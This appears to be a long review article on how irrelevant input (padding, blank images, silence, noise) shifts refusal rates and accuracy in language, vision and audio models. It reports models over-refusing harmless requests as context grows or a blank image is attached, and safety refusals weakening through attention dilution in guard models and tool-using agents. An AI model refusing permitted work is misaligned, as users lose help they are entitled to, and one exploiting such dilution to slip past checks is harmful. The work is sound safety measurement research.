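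Models can also decline to answer long prompts that contain nothing harmful. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave models an invented encyclopedia and asked questions that contained a false statement about it. The correct response was to point out the error. Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined to answer with 2,000 tokens of text, but declined 70.4% of the questions with 64,000 tokens and 89.6% with 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 15.4% with 2,000 tokens to 78.8% with 512,000. The questions differed between lengths, but the rise also appeared when Eliav asked the same set at every length. The added text was relevant to the task, so this is not a test of empty input, but it shows that refusals can rise sharply without any safety concern, including in recent models.

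Random tokens create another problem, because meaningless text isn't always neutral. The published sample of Hadeliya's padding mixes real words from several languages with fragments of code, including "MONSTROUS", "GUMMIES" and "WOLFS". Some known attacks on safety training also add strings that look like nonsense. A model that has learned to associate such strings with attacks may refuse more often, while another may lose track of the task. The team also used the same random text for every model, so some effects may be specific to that text. Repeating the test with several random samples, ordinary prose and spaces would help separate these possibilities.

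### Losing sight of the harmful request

Attention dilution could explain why some models refuse less as text accumulates. *LongGuard* (2026) examines guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe for another system. When harmless text around an unsafe passage lengthened the input from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 in six guard models. Length alone did not cause the drop, because attention to unsafe content was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250 when the added text repeated the unsafe passage.

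The unsafe passage lost attention, but less than dilution alone would predict. The text became 128 times longer, so if every token had received equal attention, the passage's share would have fallen by about that factor. The models evidently kept giving unsafe tokens higher attention scores than ordinary ones. The harmless text was readable, so the result may not apply to spaces or random tokens.

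Agents that work with images show a similar pattern. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), Qwen3-VL refused to explain how to disable a door lock when it had no tools, but explained it after five tool calls. Refusal failures became more common as tool outputs accumulated, and repeating the original request and image before the final answer reduced them. This is consistent with dilution, but repeating the request also puts it closer to the answer, so the result doesn't separate the effect of added text from that of distance. Tool outputs also carry information, so they aren't empty text.

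*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in an agent's refusals appears as soon as the model has access to a tool, before anyone tells it to act or any outputs accumulate. The models still held substantial information about whether a request was harmful, but applied a different threshold for refusing. This matches Zhao's separation of harmfulness from refusal, in a new setting. It also complicates Hadeliya's results, because agents may respond to padding differently from chat models.

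Dilution can't easily explain GPT-4.1-nano's added refusals, because a weaker signal from a harmful task should make refusal less likely. Long text also doesn't always hide a harmful request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that 15 leading models generally refused harmful requests stated openly in long prompts. They refused less often when they had to assemble the request from scattered fragments.

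### Spaces between digits in a current model

The closest test on a leading model of late 2026 comes from *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), which looked for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. The prompts asked Claude models to write a short phrase and a long number, then finish with one of four fruits. In one version, the prompt showed a 40-digit number with a space between each pair of digits and asked the model to write it without spaces. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 44% of these harmless requests, but the model refused none when the prompt showed the number without spaces.

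Spaces may not be the whole explanation, because the two versions also had different instructions. In the spaced version, refusals varied with the number's length and its digits. Fable refused 0.1% of requests with 25 digits, 48% with 28 and 53% with 31. It refused 37% of requests with a different 40-digit number, and changing only the first three digits of the original number lowered the rate to 9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 refused none of the spaced requests.

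These refusals came back with no text, so they may have come from a separate filter rather than from Fable itself. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a refusal rate can combine requests stopped by the provider's classifier, refusals written by the model, and answers removed by a filter afterwards. Of the six models tested, Claude Opus 5 was the only one for which the provider's classifier blocked a substantial share of requests. Some prompts also produced both refusals and answers when sent four times unchanged, so refusal studies need a noise floor just as accuracy studies do.

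A filter that reacts to spaced digits would still affect users, but researchers would learn little from it about the refusal direction or the chat template inside the model. They can rule out an outside filter by running open models on their own machines, where they can also measure the hidden states directly.

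## Does a blank image change whether a model refuses?

Attaching a plain white image to a text request changes how readily most open vision-language models refuse it, but the direction varies. Zhang and colleagues found that a white canvas nearly doubled Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmless requests. They tested 17 open models from nine families. Five of these models have a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off, and the team tested them both ways, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image clearly changed the overall readiness to refuse in 17 settings, raising it in ten and lowering it in seven.

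Each setting used 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, all from OR-Bench, a benchmark built to study over-refusal. Another open model, Gemma-4-31B, labelled each response as a direct refusal, an indirect refusal or an answer. Both direct and indirect refusals counted as refusals.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A model may refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognizing them, or because it now refuses all requests more often. Signal detection theory, a method used in psychology, separates these possibilities. It assumes that each request produces some evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when this evidence passes a fixed threshold. It also assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve for each type of request, with a higher average for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

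Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H)+z(F)\bigr)$$

The sensitivity *d′* is the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations. The refusal threshold *c* is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the curves. A lower *c* means the model refuses more. Zhang and colleagues report the drop in *c* as the threshold shift, so a positive shift means more refusals. The calculation for Qwen3-VL-2B follows.

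| Input | *H* | *F* | *z(H)* | *z(F)* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 90.1% | 40.0% | 1.28 | −0.25 | 1.53 | −0.52 |
| Text and blank image | 96.8% | 74.1% | 1.84 | 0.65 | 1.19 | −1.25 |

The threshold shift is +0.73. Refusals rose by 34.1 points for harmless requests but only 6.7 points for harmful ones, largely because the model already refused nine in ten harmful requests. If only the threshold had moved, the model would have refused about 68% of the harmless requests and 98% of the harmful ones. It actually refused 74.1% and 96.8%, so its refusals also separated the two sets slightly less well.

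That loss of sensitivity may not be real, because the formulas assume that both bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal widths when language models answered factual questions. For models trained to follow instructions, a measure that equals 1 when the widths are equal was 0.52 to 0.63. If refusals behave similarly, moving the line alone would change *z(H)* by 0.52 to 0.63 times as much as *z(F)*. In Qwen3-VL-2B, *z(H)* changed 0.62 times as much as *z(F)*, so a moving line could explain the entire change.

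Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't rely on bell curves. They counted the requests that the model refused only when the image was present and those that it answered only when the image was present. For Qwen3-VL-2B, there were about twelve new refusals for every new answer on harmless requests, and about five for every new answer on harmful ones.

### Stricter and looser models

The table shows nine of the 22 settings, from the largest shift toward refusal to the largest shift away from it. Each pair of percentages gives the refusal rate without and with the blank image.

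| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Threshold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% → 23.0% | 71.0% → 89.2% | +0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% | +0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3% → 77.6% | 96.9% → 98.5% | +0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 40.6% → 42.5% | 97.1% → 97.9% | +0.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 81.4% → 71.1% | 98.6% → 98.9% | −0.12 (not clear) |
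| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% | −0.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8% → 27.8% | 97.5% → 93.4% | −0.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" version | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% | −0.85 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 22.9% → 3.0% | 90.7% → 71.0% | −0.95 |

In all 14 settings where refusals changed clearly for both harmful and harmless requests, they changed in the same direction. A shift in the model's threshold for refusing would produce this pattern, whereas better recognition of harm would increase refusals of harmful requests and reduce refusals of harmless ones.

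Pixtral-12B is an exception to the pattern. Its refusals of harmful requests fell by half, while its refusals of harmless ones stayed near 4%. Its sensitivity, meaning how well its refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, dropped by 0.75, much more than its threshold moved.

The count of 17 is fairly robust. A second judge model, Llama 3 70B, agreed with the first on 95.3% of the answers and found clear shifts in 18 settings. The two judges agreed on the direction of every shift that both found clear. Sixteen of the 17 shifts also remained clear under a stricter statistical test that corrects for 22 comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-VL-32B's shift of +0.09, barely larger than the biggest difference between two runs of the same test (0.08).

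Four of the five settings without a clear threshold shift still showed a clear change on harmless requests. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's refusal rate on these requests fell by 10 points with the image. It refused almost all the harmful requests with or without the image. When a refusal rate is that close to 100%, a few answers can change *z(H)* a lot, which makes the threshold estimate imprecise.

Nobody has explained why some models become stricter and others looser. A model's initial strictness doesn't determine the direction, because the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B had almost the same refusal rates without an image and then moved in opposite directions. Reasoning doesn't determine it either. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking shifted further toward refusal than any other model, and InternVL3.5-8B became slightly stricter with reasoning on and looser with it off. Two versions of LLaVA-1.5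 also moved in opposite directions, so training is a natural candidate to investigate.

A model that refuses less often isn't necessarily more harmful, because its answers may be vague or useless. Zhang and colleagues did not grade the answers, so the fall in LLaVA's refusal rate from 61.8% to 29.3% is an upper limit on what someone with harmful intentions would gain. The team tested only open models, run on its own machines without the filters that commercial services may add.

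### Photographs, image sizes and filler text

The image's content makes little difference in most models. The team replaced the blank white image with one photograph, or with twenty everyday photographs in rotation. Across the 22 settings, the shifts from the single photograph correlated at 0.97 with those from the blank image, and the shifts from the twenty photographs correlated at 0.93. The average shift was also nearly the same size, at 0.42 for the blank image and 0.43 in both photograph tests.

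A few models responded differently. With reasoning off, GLM-4.6V-Flash barely changed with the blank image (−0.05) but became much less likely to refuse with the twenty photographs (−0.54). Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct shifted by +0.64 with the blank image and only +0.12 with the photographs.

The presence of a blank image mattered more than its size. Qwen3-VL-2B shifted by +0.76 with a small blank image of 194 tokens, +0.74 with the standard one of 770 and +0.77 with a large one of 3,074. In the 15 settings that showed a clear shift and were also tested with different sizes or numbers of blank images, none of these changes reversed the shift's direction. The number of images did affect the size of the shift in some models. Four small images shifted Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct by +1.24, about twice as much as one standard image.

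An image also makes the input longer, so the team sent neutral filler text of the same token length without an image. In 11 of the 15 settings, the text did not reproduce the image's effect. It moved the threshold much less in nine of them and in the opposite direction in the other two. For instance, the threshold for GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning on shifted by −0.56 with the image and +0.41 with the text.

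In the other four settings (MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off, Gemma-3-12B, and InternVL3.5-8B with reasoning on and off), the filler text moved the threshold about as far as the image or further. But the filler came before the request, where it could change how the model encoded the request, while the image came after it. When the team put the filler after the request too, the image had a clearly larger effect than the text in Gemma and in InternVL with reasoning off. Added length might still account for the whole effect in MiMo with reasoning off and InternVL with reasoning on.

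Harmless text can itself change how often a model refuses. A fixed passage of filler raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests from 4.5% to 29.6%, more than the blank image did. The filler was ordinary readable prose, so these tests don't show what an equally long run of spaces would do.

### Where the image acts inside the model

Zhang and colleagues ran four tests to find where the image has its effect. The first used 19 settings in which the image came after the request, so under the causal rule it could not change how the model encoded the request. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of them, so the image must act later.

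In the second test, the team left the image in the input but prevented every later token from attending to it. The table gives the refusal rates for five models.

| Model and requests | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
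| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmful | 87.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |

Blocking attention moved every rate back toward the text-only level, although the Kimi-VL result could be chance because that test used only 100 requests. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the block mainly affected refusals that the image had added. It reversed 27 of those 37 refusals, but only 3 of the 45 that the model gave with or without the image. Most of the effect came from the first 27 of Qwen's 36 layers, and blocking attention in the last nine alone made no clear difference.

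With attention to the image blocked, MiMo-VL and Qwen3-VL-8B still refused harmless requests 9 or 10 points more often than with text alone. The image's content can't be responsible, because later tokens couldn't attend to it. The cause may be a positional gap, since the blocked image still moves later tokens to later positions, as masked filler did in experiments by Du and colleagues and by Liu. The block itself might also disturb the model, and Zhang and colleagues had no control to separate these two explanations.

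The result is harder to interpret for LLaVA, where the image comes before the request. The block also stops the request's tokens from attending to the image, so the effect could arise either while the model encodes the request or at the end of the input.

The third test used the refusal direction described by Zhao and colleagues. The team measured the model's position along this direction at the last input token, before the model had written anything. They used text-only requests to work out how this position relates to the chance of refusal, then used the positions measured with the image to predict how much refusals of harmless requests would change.

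| Model | Predicted change in refusals | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +15.4 points | +27.6 points |
| LLaVA Clean | −13.3 | −16.6 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | −50.8 | −23.7 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | −2.1 | +19.0 |
| LLaVA Mixed | −0.2 | +15.2 |

In the first three models, the internal signal moved in the same direction as refusals. But the predicted 51-point drop for MiMo-VL is impossible, because the model refused only about 44% of these requests without an image. The relation that held for text evidently doesn't carry over exactly to inputs with an image. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed, the signal hardly moved, even though refusals rose by 15 to 19 points. Poor measurement probably isn't the reason in Kimi-VL, where the same signal separated refused from answered text requests very well. The image seems to affect that model in a way the signal doesn't capture.

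An earlier explanation also fits only some of these results. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reports that adding an image moves a model's hidden states toward those of safe requests, so that about 70% of unsafe instructions look safe. This shift would make models refuse less, which fits LLaVA Clean but not Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, whose refusal signal moved the other way, or the other settings that became stricter.

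The fourth test changed the hidden state directly. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the team calculated the average change that the blank image caused in the last input token's hidden state at layer 18. They added this change to the hidden state for requests without an image and subtracted it for requests with one. As a control, they did the same with a random vector of equal size.

| Input | Unchanged | Image's difference added or removed | Random vector added or removed |
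|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless requests, text only | 44 refused | 65 refused (added) | 39 refused |
| The same requests with the blank image | 81 refused | 64 refused (removed) | 79 refused |

Changing one token at one layer reproduced about half of the image's effect. This is the best evidence that the image acts late, on the decision to refuse, but it comes from one model and 100 harmless requests. None of the four tests shows whether the image also changes how the model represents the harmfulness of a request.

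### A study that concluded the text decides

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". (This is a different group from the one that studied silence.) Zhang and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect. The two studies share five models, and their measurements agree much more closely than their conclusions.

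Li and colleagues tested ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They took harmful requests from two published benchmarks and kept the 472 that at least eight of the models refused as plain text. They sent each request with no image, a blank white image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, or the request itself drawn as an image in three styles. For comparison, they paired the same images with clearly safe questions. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table compares refusal rates without and with a blank image in the five shared models, with reasoning off where that is an option.

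| Model | Harmful requests, Li | Harmful requests, Zhang | Plainly safe questions, Li | Risky-sounding harmless requests, Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% → 95.6% | 90.1% → 96.8% | 6.1% → 15.3% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% → 98.5% | 96.9% → 98.5% | 2.0% → 5.3% | 50.3% → 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% → 97.0% | 97.1% → 97.9% | 1.1% → 0.9% | 40.6% → 42.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 99.2% → 99.1% | 2.4% → 3.1% | 87.4% → 83.9% |
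| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% → 91.2% | 95.4% → 89.6% | 3.0% → 3.3% | 31.5% → 27.8% |

The two studies report almost the same figures for Qwen3-VL-8B on harmful requests, and differ mainly in their harmless ones. Li's harmless requests are so plainly safe that the models rarely refuse them, while Zhang's are borderline, so a small shift changes many answers. For example, a shift of 0.5 would raise a refusal rate of 50% to 69%, but a rate of 2% only to 6% and a rate of 98% only to 99.5%.

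Applying the threshold formula to Li's rates gives shifts of about +0.58 for Qwen3-VL-2B and +0.36 for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with +0.73 and +0.52 in Zhang's study. For the other three models, both studies give shifts of less than 0.3 in either direction. The estimates from Li's data are rough, because 1% of 472 requests is only about five answers. Still, they suggest that the blank image had a similar effect in both experiments and that Li's choice of requests made that effect hard to see.

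Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to requests that models reliably refuse as text, and they describe Qwen3-VL-2B as an exception that becomes stricter with any image. Including only requests that models refused as plain text may also bias the comparison slightly, because some requests probably got in through a chance refusal, which would make the text-only refusal rates a little too high.

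Their conclusion holds for requests that are plainly safe or plainly harmful. Without an image, the ten models' refusal rates were 78 to 97 percentage points higher for the harmful requests than for the safe ones. Adding a blank image changed either rate by at most 10 points. The wording of these requests therefore affects refusal far more than a blank image does. But when a harmless request sounds risky, a blank image can change whether a model refuses.

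Li's data conflict with Zhang's on photographs. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 15.3% of safe questions when a blank image was attached and 37.1% when the image was an ordinary photograph. For Gemma-4-31B, the rates were 4.9% and 19.2%. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of image. One possible reason is that a model given a safe question and an unrelated photograph may reply that the picture doesn't help, and a judge could count that as a refusal. Neither study tested this.

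Li's team also looked inside the models and found an average of 88 neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total, that help produce refusals of harmful text. When the team set these neurons to their average values for safe requests, refusals of directly harmful requests fell by 43 points on average, and refusals of a neutral question about a harmful picture fell by 20 points. The team searched in the same way for neurons that respond to harmful pictures and found at most nine in any model. Switching those off had no consistent effect. These findings are compatible with Zhang's results, because a blank image could change refusals by acting on the same mechanism that handles text. The shift in the refusal signal of three models suggests that it does.

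### The same analysis applied to system prompts

The threshold is also the part of a model's refusal behavior that written instructions change most consistently. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used the same formulas to measure the effect of system prompts on 13 models. They wrote eight types of prompt, including one that prioritizes direct answers and one that prioritizes refusing unsafe requests. Each type had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with instructions for when the model is unsure.

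The average threshold was 0.30 for prompts that emphasized refusal and 0.55 for prompts that emphasized answering. All 13 models were stricter when the prompt emphasized refusal. Average sensitivity ranged from 2.25 to 2.46 across types of prompt, but the prompts that improved it differed between models. More explicit instructions lowered the average threshold from 0.51 to 0.36 and barely changed sensitivity.

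Instructing a model to prioritize refusing instead of answering therefore moved the threshold by an average of 0.25. In Zhang's study, a blank image moved it up or down by an average of 0.42. The models and requests differed, so the comparison is loose, but an image that nobody mentioned had at least as large an effect as an instruction about refusal.

Gupta and Tanwisuth included three leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but tested their refusals on only 28 to 30 requests each. Their refusal labels are also less reliable than Zhang's. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did most of the judging, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 answers. Most disagreements were over answers that offered safe help, which this analysis counts as non-refusals.

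### When the question is about the picture

None of the requests in Zhang's study mentioned an image. If someone asks what an X-ray shows but attaches a blank picture, the blankness matters because it makes the question unanswerable. Models often respond as though the picture were not blank.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about pictures without attaching any. For example, they asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The models confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases on average. With instructions typical of image benchmarks, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When asked for a diagnosis from medical images that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis.

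Such answers can also be correct. On six image benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when Asadi and colleagues removed the images. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. The team suggests that the model becomes more cautious when told to guess and makes less use of subtle patterns in the questions.

Newer models make the same mistake when they receive a useless image instead of none. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions paired with either a black image or one unrelated to the question. The paper's figures imply that GPT-5.4 answered without expressing doubt in about 97% of these cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in about 76%. When the prompt also asked the model to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, Claude wrongly accepted it in only about 15%. The model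 can usually recognize a useless image when asked, so much of the failure comes from not checking.

Models also tend to underestimate how much a missing picture matters. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) asked ten models whether restoring missing input would change their answers, and then restored it. In 78 of 80 comparisons, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted.

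*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training. When the answer is easy to predict from the question alone, a model that ignores the picture gets nearly the same training score as one that uses it. Standard training also contains no blank or mismatched pictures, so it never rewards a model for declining to answer.

To test a remedy, Ahmed and colleagues trained models to answer questions when given the right picture and to decline when given a black image or either of two kinds of wrong picture. This training reduced the share of questions paired with black images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if it had seen the evidence from 73.9% to 0.4%. But the share of questions it failed to answer when given the right picture rose from 2.6% to 14.8%. In a separate test, training with only the right picture and a black one solved the problem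 for black images, but the model still answered 91.6% of questions paired with wrong pictures.

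## What do silence and background noise do to models that take audio?

When a model that takes audio answers a written question, attaching a few seconds of silence can change its answer, even though the task has nothing to do with sound. Speech recognizers may also write sentences that nobody spoke when they transcribe a silent part of a recording.

### Written questions with sound attached

The silence study by Li and colleagues tested six open audio-language models with about 3 to 24 billion parameters. The models answered written questions from GSM8K, MMLU and the ARC science test. Each question came with no audio, five seconds of silence, five seconds of faint static, or a clip of everyday sound such as rain. The table shows accuracy for two of the models, with the flip rate in brackets.

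| Model and test | No audio | Silence | Static | Everyday sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, GSM8K | 79.2% | 79.2% (10.2%) | 78.6% (9.6%) | 77.9% (10.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, ARC | 77.8% | 77.7% (9.0%) | 77.1% (10.1%) | 76.5% (11.4%) |
| Phi-4-multimodal, GSM8K | 81.2% | 80.2% (13.0%) | 80.3% (14.4%) | 79.0% (14.6%) |
| Phi-4-multimodal, ARC | 78.8% | 76.3% (15.7%) | 74.4% (16.6%) | 75.4% (16.2%) |

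Li and colleagues conclude that irrelevant audio lowers accuracy in every model, but the evidence is much stronger for Phi-4 than for Qwen. On ARC's 1,172 questions, silence turned about 107 of Phi-4's answers from right to wrong and 77 from wrong to right, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Static lowered accuracy more, and that drop would arise by chance well under 0.1% of the time. None of the drops for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B in the table is large enough to rule out chance.

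*Selective Listening* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the loss in Phi-4 by pairing written questions with everyday sounds or five seconds of unrelated speech. Phi-4's accuracy on ARC fell from 81.7% to 75.5% with the sounds and to 73.2% with the speech. With everyday sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on MMLU only moved from 67.4% to 67.6%, but 817 answers changed from right to wrong, 840 from wrong to right, and 598 from one wrong option to another.

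When Li and colleagues lengthened the silence from 1 to 30 seconds or made the static louder, accuracy fell and the models changed more of their answers. Larger models changed fewer answers than smaller ones of the same design.

Very faint noise can also affect how a model represents sound. *Quieter Than the Room*, a 2026 study of speech encoders, added noise to the pauses in recordings. In five encoders, noise 24 to 34 decibels below the recording's estimated background changed the vectors about as much as a second take of the same speech did. A change in the vectors doesn't necessarily change a model's answer.

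### How many answers would have changed anyway?

Li and colleagues did not rerun the plain questions, so some of the flips may be ordinary variation between runs. This matters most for their finding that silence becomes more disruptive at higher temperatures. The model chooses its words more randomly at those temperatures, so flips would become more common even if silence had no effect. For example, if a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly each time, exactly one of two independent runs will be correct 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

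Sun and colleagues' data give a rough estimate of how much the answers of a related model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, vary between runs without audio. One of the remedies they tested removes the audio before the model answers a written question. Comparing the answers given with this remedy to the text-only answers in effect compares two text-only runs, although the paper doesn't present it that way.

| Input to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Flip rate, ARC | Flip rate, 1,000 MMLU questions |
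|---|---|---|
| Question with everyday sounds | 8.2% | 13.0% |
| Question with the sounds removed | 2.9% | 4.7% |

The second row is about a third of the first, so most of the flips in this model probably come from the audio. The share that comes from other causes may be different for the models Li and colleagues tested. It is likely to be higher for the two Voxtral models, because they ran only those two with some random sampling.

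When everyday sounds turned a right answer wrong, the right answer's score was often only slightly ahead partway through the model's reasoning. Sun and colleagues found an average lead of 0.21 for these questions and 3.74 for questions whose answers stayed the same. The strength of the audio signal inside the model differed by less than 2% between the two groups. Some of the gap in scores is unavoidable, because the team measured it with the sound present and chose the first group for ending in a wrong answer.

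### Instructions, voting and removing the audio

Li and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was an instruction before each question: "Focus on the text or audio that contains useful information." It made little consistent difference. With silence, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's flip rate on GSM8K rose slightly, from 10.2% to 10.5%, while Phi-4's on ARC fell from 15.7% to 11.0%.

The second remedy was majority voting, in which the model answered each question eight times at a temperature of 0.5 and its most common answer was used. This cut Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's flip rate with silence from 10.2% to 4.3% and raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 85.3%.

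Voting would reduce flips even if silence had no effect. In the example of a question with a 70% chance of success, if all wrong answers are the same and ties are broken at random, the majority of eight answers is right about 87% of the time. Two rounds of voting then disagree 22% of the time, compared with 42% for two single answers. The fall in Qwen's flip rate may therefore come mostly from less random variation.

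On ARC, silence and everyday sounds reduced Phi-4's accuracy more with voting than without it. With voting, its accuracy was 83.7% without audio, 79.6% with silence and 76.2% with everyday sounds. Silence thus lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, compared with 2.6 without voting, and everyday sounds lowered it by 7.5 points, compared with 3.4. Voting reduces random errors, but it preserves an error that the audio makes the model repeat in most of its eight answers. Voting also took seven to nine times as long as a single answer in Sun's tests with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

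Sun and colleagues instead turned down the audio inside the model. They multiplied the output of one late layer in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's audio encoder by 0.25, which reduced the flip rate on ARC with everyday sounds from 8.2% to 6.5%. But the same change made the model almost useless for transcription, raising its word error rate from 17.7% to 98.6%. (The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words actually spoken.)

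They therefore applied the change only when the instruction contained no word such as "listen", "audio" or "transcribe". This kept transcription intact and lowered the flip rate in all 16 combinations of model, test and sound. In a separate test of 240 instructions, however, the word list was right only half the time. It missed all 80 requests that needed the audio but used none of the listed words.

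Removing the audio worked better for written questions than turning it down, and took about half as long. Both methods require deciding whether a request depends on the audio, but a wrong decision to remove it would leave the model with no audio at all.

### Transcripts of things nobody said

The correct transcript of silence is empty, but Whisper, the speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022, often writes something. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) checked Whisper's transcripts of interviews from AphasiaBank, a collection that includes people with aphasia, a language disorder. It found invented text in 187 of 13,140 ten-second segments (1.4%), according to Healthcare Brew (2024). About 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. In one of Koenecke's examples, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper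 added sentences about a "terror knife" and killing people. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer pauses, so the errors affected people with aphasia more.

Hallucination rates are far higher for recordings without speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such files, including environmental sounds, static and pure silence. The model wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them.

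The rate depends heavily on what counts as an invention. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested the same model on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room. The model wrote words for 61.9% of the clips and some text, if only a full stop, for all of them.

The length of a sound also affects how often Whisper invents text. Barański and colleagues cut or repeated 200 sounds to different lengths, and Whisper invented text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

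### Why Whisper writes when nobody speaks

Whisper pairs an audio encoder with a decoder that works much like a language model. The decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, choosing each token based on both the sound and the text it has already written. Zolkepli argues that when the sound gives little evidence about the next word, the decoder relies on what it learned about ordinary text and writes something fluent.

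The same decoder that produces the erroneous text also estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and Whisper's standard software discards the text when this probability is high enough. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) found that with this filter on, Whisper large-v3 still wrote text for 44% of 800 environmental sounds.

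In Barański's test, "thank you" made up 25% of the invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Others were credits for subtitle writers, such as "subtitles by the amara org community". Barański and colleagues attribute these phrases to training on video transcripts. Phrases like these often appear in captions at the end of a video, when nobody is speaking, so Whisper could have learned to associate them with silence.

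A second experiment supports this idea. Barański and colleagues took 80 speech recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly, added silence or other sounds before or after the speech, and checked the new transcripts for endless repetition and for phrases from a list of those Whisper often invents. With added silence, 17% of the transcripts had at least one of these faults, and about two-thirds of the faulty ones contained a listed phrase. With other sounds, 21% were faulty, but only about a fifth of those contained a listed phrase, and most had repetition instead. Silence is therefore more likely than other sounds to produce stock phrases. None of these studies examined Whisper's training recordings, so the link to captions remains an inference.

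A recognizer without this kind of decoder invents much less text. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested two recognizers on 8,732 short clips of city sounds. Whisper large-v3 wrote something for 99.97% of them, most often the single word "so", while Conformer-CTC wrote something for 13.5%. Conformer-CTC labels each short slice of sound with a piece of text or a blank, so it can leave slices without speech blank. The two recognizers also had different training data, which may account for some of the gap.

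Other recognizers with language-model decoders have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, tested four systems, including Qwen3-ASR and a fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, on files that contained only noise. The systems produced text for 25% to 36% of the files.

### Are a few attention heads responsible?

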